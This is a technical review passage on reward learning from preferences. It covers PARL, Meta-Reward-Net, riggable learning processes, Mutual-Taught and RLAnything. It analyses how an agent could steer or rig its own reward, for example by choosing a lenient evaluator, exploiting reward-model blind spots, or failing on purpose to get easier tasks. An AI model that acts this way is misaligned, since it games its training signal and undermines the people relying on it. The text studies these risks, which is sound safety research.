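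*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) also uses several camera views in its reward model, because a wrist camera can show fine progress that the robot's arm hides from other cameras. Some tasks may need more than images. *VLP* (2025), which trains a model to give preferences between robot videos, warns that wrong preferences become more likely when video and language cannot fully express the task, as in complex assembly.

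Information about the true state can fill some of these gaps. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's state to repair the drawer reward without any new labels. After each attempt, they copied the state, moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. In the new images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the real arm, with 10.8% wrong-drawer failures.

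Longer clips could expose a fake grasp by showing whether the object moves when the hand lifts. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, and that they were often easier to judge in Atari because they gave more context. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which evaluators spent most of their time watching rather than working out the situation. This saves labour but does not ensure that a clip includes the moment when a fake becomes obvious. No experiment has yet tested whether longer clips prevent fake grasps, and they would not help if the robot never tried to lift the object.

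## Treating the two as one optimisation problem, and the risk that the policy steers its reward

Most remedies so far change one part of the training loop, such as the choice of queries or the rewards in the replay buffer. Another approach treats the policy and the reward model as a single optimisation problem, so that each update to the reward model accounts for how the agent will respond. This could make better use of scarce feedback, but it might also let the agent steer the reward model towards rewards that are easy to earn.

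### Two nested problems

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, describe joint training as two nested problems. The lower level is ordinary policy training. For a reward model with parameters $\phi$, the best policy parameters are those that maximise predicted return:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The upper level chooses the reward model. It looks for the parameters that best predict the evaluator's answers about the policy which that same reward model produces:

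$$\max_\phi\ G(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*(\phi))}\big[\log \hat P_\phi(\mu \mid \sigma^1,\sigma^2)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*(\phi))$ stands for comparisons between segments of that policy's behaviour. A change in $\phi$ affects $G$ in two ways:

$$\nabla_\phi G = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \hat P_\phi\big]}_{\text{better fit to the same comparisons}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat P_\phi \cdot \nabla_\phi \log p_{\theta^*(\phi)}(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)\big]}_{\text{different comparisons}}$$

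where $p_{\theta^*(\phi)}$ is the probability that the policy produces the two segments. Ordinary alternating training leaves out the term for different comparisons. It refits the reward model as if the comparisons were a fixed dataset and then trains the policy, so the effect on the data appears only in the next round.

Including the term does not always improve the policy. In an invented example, a robot can walk or hop, and the evaluator prefers a walking clip to a hopping clip 90% of the time. The reward model gives all walking clips one score and all hopping clips another, so when both clips show the same gait, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The policy walks with the same probability that the reward model gives to the walking clip being preferred over a hopping clip.

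Alternating updates settle at 90% walking, where refitting the reward model no longer changes it. Only 18% of random pairs then mix the two gaits, and the average loss is 0.63. If the reward model instead gives walking a 75% chance, the robot walks less and 37.5% of pairs are mixed. The model predicts mixed pairs less well than before, but they are still easier to predict than pairs showing the same gait, where it can only guess. The average loss therefore falls to 0.58, so the two-level objective favours a reward model that underrates walking.

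The same term would push towards better policies if the upper level measured true return, but a preference-based learner cannot observe it. PARL's general form allows other upper-level objectives and a penalty on the reward parameters, but the example applies to the version for preference learning, which scores the reward model on how well it predicts answers.

### How PARL computes the missing term

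The missing term depends on how the best policy would change if the reward model changed. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate this without retraining the policy for every possible change. At the best policy, the gradient of predicted return $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. It has to stay zero as $\phi$ changes, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} V\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta} V\big)^{-1}$$

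For example, if $V = \phi\theta - \theta^2$, the best $\theta$ is $\phi/2$. The mixed derivative is 1 and the second derivative in $\theta$ is −2, so the formula gives 0.5, which matches the derivative of $\phi/2$.

Their algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps on the current reward and treats the resulting policy as approximately optimal. It then estimates the full gradient of $G$ from that policy's behaviour, updates the reward model, and repeats.

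Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of $G$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ reward updates. The reward model therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer improve $G$, but this does not guarantee a high true return. The proof assumes exact first and second derivatives, smooth rewards and policies, and a single best setting of the policy's parameters. Neural networks violate the last assumption, because many different weights can produce the same policy. Exact second derivatives are also impractical for large networks, since a policy with 100,000 parameters has 10 billion of them.

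The experiments used the two-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button, with scripted evaluators that imitated some human mistakes. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. After 500,000 steps, the robot trained with A-PARL opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

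These comparisons with PEBBLE and SURF don't show how much of A-PARL's gain comes from the extra gradient term, because A-PARL also fits its reward model to the current policy's behaviour, which QPA showed can help on its own.

### Meta-Reward-Net

A year earlier, Liu, Bai and colleagues had proposed *Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN), a two-level method for preference-based learning. Its upper level tests the critic on answers the evaluator has already given. The comparisons stay fixed during each update, so MRN accounts for the reward model's effect on the critic but not its effect on future data.

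MRN runs on top of PEBBLE. At intervals of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, it makes a two-level update:

1. It copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current reward model's scores.
2. It uses the copy to predict the evaluator's past answers. The Bradley-Terry formula takes the critic's value for each segment's opening state and action in place of the segment's total reward:

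$$P_\theta[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s^1_0,a^1_0)}{\exp Q_\theta(s^1_0,a^1_0)+\exp Q_\theta(s^2_0,a^2_0)}$$

3. It traces the prediction error back through the critic's training step and adjusts the reward model to reduce it.
4. It recomputes the rewards and updates the real critic and the policy.

Suppose the evaluator preferred segment 1, but the copied critic assigns a value of 2.0 to segment 1's opening action and 2.5 to segment 2's. The critic then gives the evaluator's choice a probability of only 0.38. If both opening actions are in the training batch, the update raises the reward for segment 1's opening action and lowers it for segment 2's, because these changes would have moved the critic towards the evaluator's choice.

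Liu and colleagues keep the usual loss on comparisons as well, so that the reward model still fits the answers directly.

The critic's value is an imperfect substitute for a segment's total reward. It also includes rewards after the segment ends, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward, 61% of the value comes from beyond the first 50 steps. The critic also assumes that the current policy chooses every action after the first. An evaluator may reject an old segment that starts well but ends in a fall, even if the current policy would not fall from the same start. The update would then treat the critic's high value for the opening action as a mistake, although that value is correct.

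Liu and colleagues tested MRN on six robot-arm and three locomotion tasks, with a perfect scripted evaluator and ten runs per task. MRN did better than PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO when the evaluator gave few answers. On the two-legged walker and the door task, the differences in performance between the methods shrank as the number of answers rose from 100 to 2,000.

Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' outputs with true values. On the walker task, the mean squared error was 0.12 for PEBBLE, 0.10 for MRN and 0.07 for SAC trained on the true reward. On the door task, the errors were 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45. They expected this order, but the differences between PEBBLE and MRN are no larger than the spread between runs.

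They prove that the gradients of both levels approach zero, given smooth losses, bounded gradients and suitable learning rates. As with PARL, this shows that training settles but doesn't show that the policy does the task well.

### Independent scores for Meta-Reward-Net

Metcalf and colleagues ran MRN alongside PEBBLE when they tested REED, their method of training the reward model to predict what happens next. The scores below are fractions of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over each run, with preferences from a perfect evaluator.

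| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Two-legged walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Four-legged walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Four-legged walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Sweep into hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
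| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The paper probably swapped MRN's 0.83 and REED's 0.31 on the four-legged walk. Undoing the swap lowers MRN's average to 0.52. Nearly all of MRN's advantage over PEBBLE comes from the four-legged walk, since MRN averages 0.47 on the other four tasks and PEBBLE averages 0.45.

MRN's advantage over PEBBLE also disappeared when Metcalf and colleagues averaged over several kinds of evaluator, including two that give wrong answers. PEBBLE then scored 0.53 and MRN 0.50. Liu and colleagues list MRN's dependence on feedback quality as a limitation. MRN uses each answer twice, once to fit the reward model and once to test the critic, so a wrong answer may do more damage than in PEBBLE.

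### Riggable and influenceable learning

The methods above adjust the reward model with the agent in mind. An agent might also adjust its own behaviour with the reward model in mind. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that knows how its actions affect what it will learn about its reward. Such an agent maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

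where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about its environment, and $\rho$ is the learning process, which assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ given the history. The agent's actions affect both what it does and which reward function will judge it.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal it. Formally, there must be a distribution $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ over reward functions for each possible environment $\mu$, such that for every complete history

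$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

A process is **unriggable** if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. From any partial history $h_m$, the expected reward function

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. If it depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

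Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after any history, so the same behaviour is best for both. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments and unusual reward functions, such as 1.5 times one original reward minus 0.5 times another.

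An unriggable process can still go badly wrong if the agent can influence it. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent switches and tries to lose.

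### A choice between two evaluators

Suppose a robot can choose which of two evaluators will label its work, and it does the same job whichever it chooses. The job gets a return of 10 under a lenient standard and 4 under a strict one. Whether the robot can rig the process depends on how the evaluators get their standards.

| Evaluators' standards | Return if the first evaluator labels | Return if the second evaluator labels | Learning process |
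|---|---|---|---|
| The first is lenient, the second strict | 10 | 4 | Riggable |
| Each is lenient or strict with equal chance, independently | 7 on average | 7 on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both share one standard, lenient or strict with equal chance | 7 on average | 7 on average | Uninfluenceable |

When the standards are independent, neither choice is better on average. But if the evaluators disagree, the robot's choice determines which standard applies, so the reward does not depend on the environment alone.

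In the riggable case, an agent that maximises $V$ chooses the lenient evaluator even if reaching it lowers the reward by 3 under both standards, because 10 − 3 = 7 is more than 4. Yet the trip makes the outcome worse by either standard, lowering the reward from 10 to 7 under the lenient one and from 4 to 1 under the strict one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy never does it if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, there is always a consistent relabelling of the reward functions that leads the best policy to do it.

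They also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid world. An agent can fetch money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent asks tells it which career to follow, and until then it treats the two careers as equally likely. The mother's answer is correct by definition, but the father is closer to the agent.

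| Parents' answers | Agent's own estimate of its return | True return | True return with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree on either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents always say "doctor", the agent avoids asking. Until it asks, half of its reward still comes from the banker's standard, so it goes straight for the money.

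The counterfactual fix is to have the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, which here means going straight to the mother. The agent's actual behaviour can't change what it would have learned under that policy, so the process is uninfluenceable. But someone has to specify the default policy and define terms such as "asking" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Online preference learning fits that description, because people keep adding answers about behaviour the agent has chosen.

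### Whether an ordinary agent has this incentive

One objection is that an ordinary agent treats its reward model as fixed in each round. In round $k$ it maximises return under $\hat r_k$, and that objective does not depend on $\hat r_{k+1}$.

If the current reward model in the example follows the strict standard, visiting the lenient evaluator scores 4 − 3 = 1 and staying scores 4. The robot stays, even though a visit would lead to higher scores later. The objection is right in this case, because a riggable learning process leads to rigging only if the agent's training credits it for changes to the reward.

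Some training loops could give that credit by accident. Suppose the loop refits the reward model partway through an episode, soon after the visit, and the replay buffer keeps each reward as it was first computed. The recorded return is then about 7 for an episode with a visit and 4 for one without. A critic trained on these rewards would learn to value the visit. Relabelling the buffer with the new, lenient model prevents this, because an old episode then scores 10 without a visit and 7 with one, so staying is again the better choice.

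The grid-world agents could learn to steer their reward more directly because their state included their current belief about the correct career. Q-learning could therefore connect asking a parent with the rewards that followed. Agents in robotics experiments do not normally observe the state of their reward model.

Researchers can also introduce the incentive themselves through how they select agents. If they train ten agents and keep the one with the highest predicted return, they will tend to keep one whose reward model happened to be lenient, even if none of the agents learned to make its reward model lenient. Comparing the agents with one fixed reward model, or by true return where it is available, avoids this.

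An agent can also influence its reward without any incentive to do so. If a robot's usual route passes the lenient evaluator in 80% of episodes, that evaluator may supply about 80% of the answers. In the earlier walking and hopping example, the robot likewise changes the feedback data by doing what currently scores well.

### Whether Meta-Reward-Net lets the policy bias its reward

Metcalf and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, are concerned that MRN may let the policy influence and bias reward learning, and they call for further investigation.

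MRN makes the reward model depend on the agent through the critic, whose values depend on the current policy. In the earlier example, the critic gave the correct answer a probability of 0.38. If another critic gave it 0.73, the same answer would change the reward less than half as much, because the change is proportional to the remaining error (0.27 instead of 0.62). Two agents could therefore learn different rewards from identical evaluator answers.

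However, this influence does not by itself favour easy rewards. The upper-level objective measures how well the critic predicts the evaluator's answers, so a higher predicted return does not in itself improve it. For example, adding the same constant to every value leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The policy update also treats the reward as fixed, so it gives the policy no incentive to steer the reward.

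A more likely problem is that MRN changes a correct reward to compensate for a critic that is lagging or mistaken. The reward might then help the current critic but mislead a new one. The small reductions in critic error are weak evidence against this, but they do not measure the reward itself. A direct test would freeze MRN's reward models and train new policies on them, as McKinney and colleagues did with ordinary reward models.

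The same concern applies more strongly to PARL's extra term, which adjusts the reward partly to change the policy's behaviour. In the two-gait example, the term made the robot walk less so that the evaluator's answers would be more predictable.

### Mutual-Taught

In both PARL and MRN, an evaluator keeps supplying preference judgements. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model and its reward model instead generate training data for each other. The method is modelled on expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity, here the ideal distribution of answers, and refitting a model to the estimate.

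In the policy step, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model ranks them. The language model then trains on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the reward step, the old and new versions of the language model both answer a set of prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new version's answers without any person checking whether they are better.

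The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval-2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Both methods started with the same 8-billion-parameter policy and the same reward model.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed reward model | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| Mutual-Taught | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | – |

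Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after round 1, before an updated reward model had been used to train the policy. That part of the lead must come from something other than the updated reward model, such as checkpoint selection or the learning rate.

A transfer test isolates the reward model better. Shi and colleagues trained a different language model, Mistral-7B, for one round with each version of the reward model. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. The updates therefore improved the reward model independently of the policy that had helped train it.

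The reward model's training data mattered too. The full method mixes comparisons between old and new policies with pairs that the original reward model ranked. When Shi and colleagues left out the policy comparisons, the win rate fell by 6.3 points. Leaving out the ranked pairs hurt the policy less but made the reward model slightly worse, possibly because it forgot some of its earlier training.

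The reward model's only outside information comes from its original training. Each update restarts from that original model, which limits how far errors build up. Two other safeguards rely on the reward model's own scores. One removes pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one, and the other stops training if the best new checkpoint wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the previous policy.

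These safeguards can miss exploitation. If the new policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates, those answers score highly, pass the filter and enter the training data as preferred. The next reward model then learns to favour these answers even more. In the repeated retraining that Wolf and colleagues tested, a separate evaluator could rank such answers lower, but Mutual-Taught has no separate evaluator during training.

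The problem appeared on a small scale in a longer run of four rounds, in which the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 34.7%, 41.0%, 44.9% and then 40.3%. In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy in 57.7% of comparisons, although GPT-4 judged it worse. The 60% threshold stopped training in time, but a 50% threshold would not have.

Shi and colleagues also prove that the average reward of ideal answers never falls during training. The proof assumes that the automatic labels are unbiased, which rules out exploitation. The guarantee is also weak, because adding 1 to every score would raise this average.

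### RLAnything

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, also update both models, but a check of the final result anchors the training. Their agents are language models that operate a computer (the OSWorld benchmark), play text-based household games (AlfWorld) or write code. In the first two settings, the environment marks each attempt as a success, $O = 1$, or a failure, $O = -1$. The reward model is another language model, which judges each step $m$ times (three in the experiments), giving $S_j = 1$ for a useful step and −1 for a useless or mistaken one. The policy's reward for a step is

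$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

and each judgment by the reward model earns $R \cdot S_j$. The default is $\lambda = 1$.

Suppose two of the three judgments call a step useful, but the attempt fails. With $\lambda = 1$, $R = -1 + 1/3 = -0.67$. The two positive judgments each receive −0.67 and the negative one receives 0.67, so training makes the reward model more critical of such steps. With $\lambda = 4$, $R = -1 + 4/3 = 0.33$. The majority then outweighs the outcome, and training reinforces the positive judgments even though the attempt failed.

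Without the outcome, the reward model would earn reward only for agreeing with its own majority. According to the formulas of Wang and colleagues, this could still improve it on average if its judgments matched the eventual outcome more than half the time, but below that rate training would make it worse. The reward model could also learn to call every step useful. Its judgments would then all agree, but its step scores would no longer help the policy choose between actions.

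Wang and colleagues tested different values of $\lambda$ on AlfWorld. Raising it from 1 to 4 in the reward model's training increased agreement with a stronger model's judgments of individual steps from 55.5% to 57.4%, but reduced accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

They also added the updates one at a time, which isolates the reward model's contribution. The policy trained on the combined reward in every version.

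| Parts updated in training | OSWorld success | AlfWorld success | Step accuracy of reward model, OSWorld | Step accuracy of reward model, AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 39.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 51.1% | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 55.6% | 88.7% | 52.4% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% | 91.3% | 56.4% |

Updating the reward model added 1.3 points on OSWorld (about three of the 230 test tasks) and 4.5 points on AlfWorld (about six of 140). On unfamiliar kinds of task, it added 0.2 points on OSWorld and 2.5 on AlfWorld. The gain was larger on AlfWorld, where the original reward model was much less accurate.

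In another test, a policy trained only on the improved reward model's judgments did better than one trained only on outcomes. The reward model had already been trained using outcomes, so this result does not show that they were unnecessary.

The policy can also influence its training through the task updates. If the policy succeeds in fewer than 20% of its attempts at a task, a language model rewrites the task to make it easier. An agent that planned across updates could therefore gain by failing on purpose. RLAnything's policy has no such incentive within an update, because training compares attempts at the same task and favours the successful ones.
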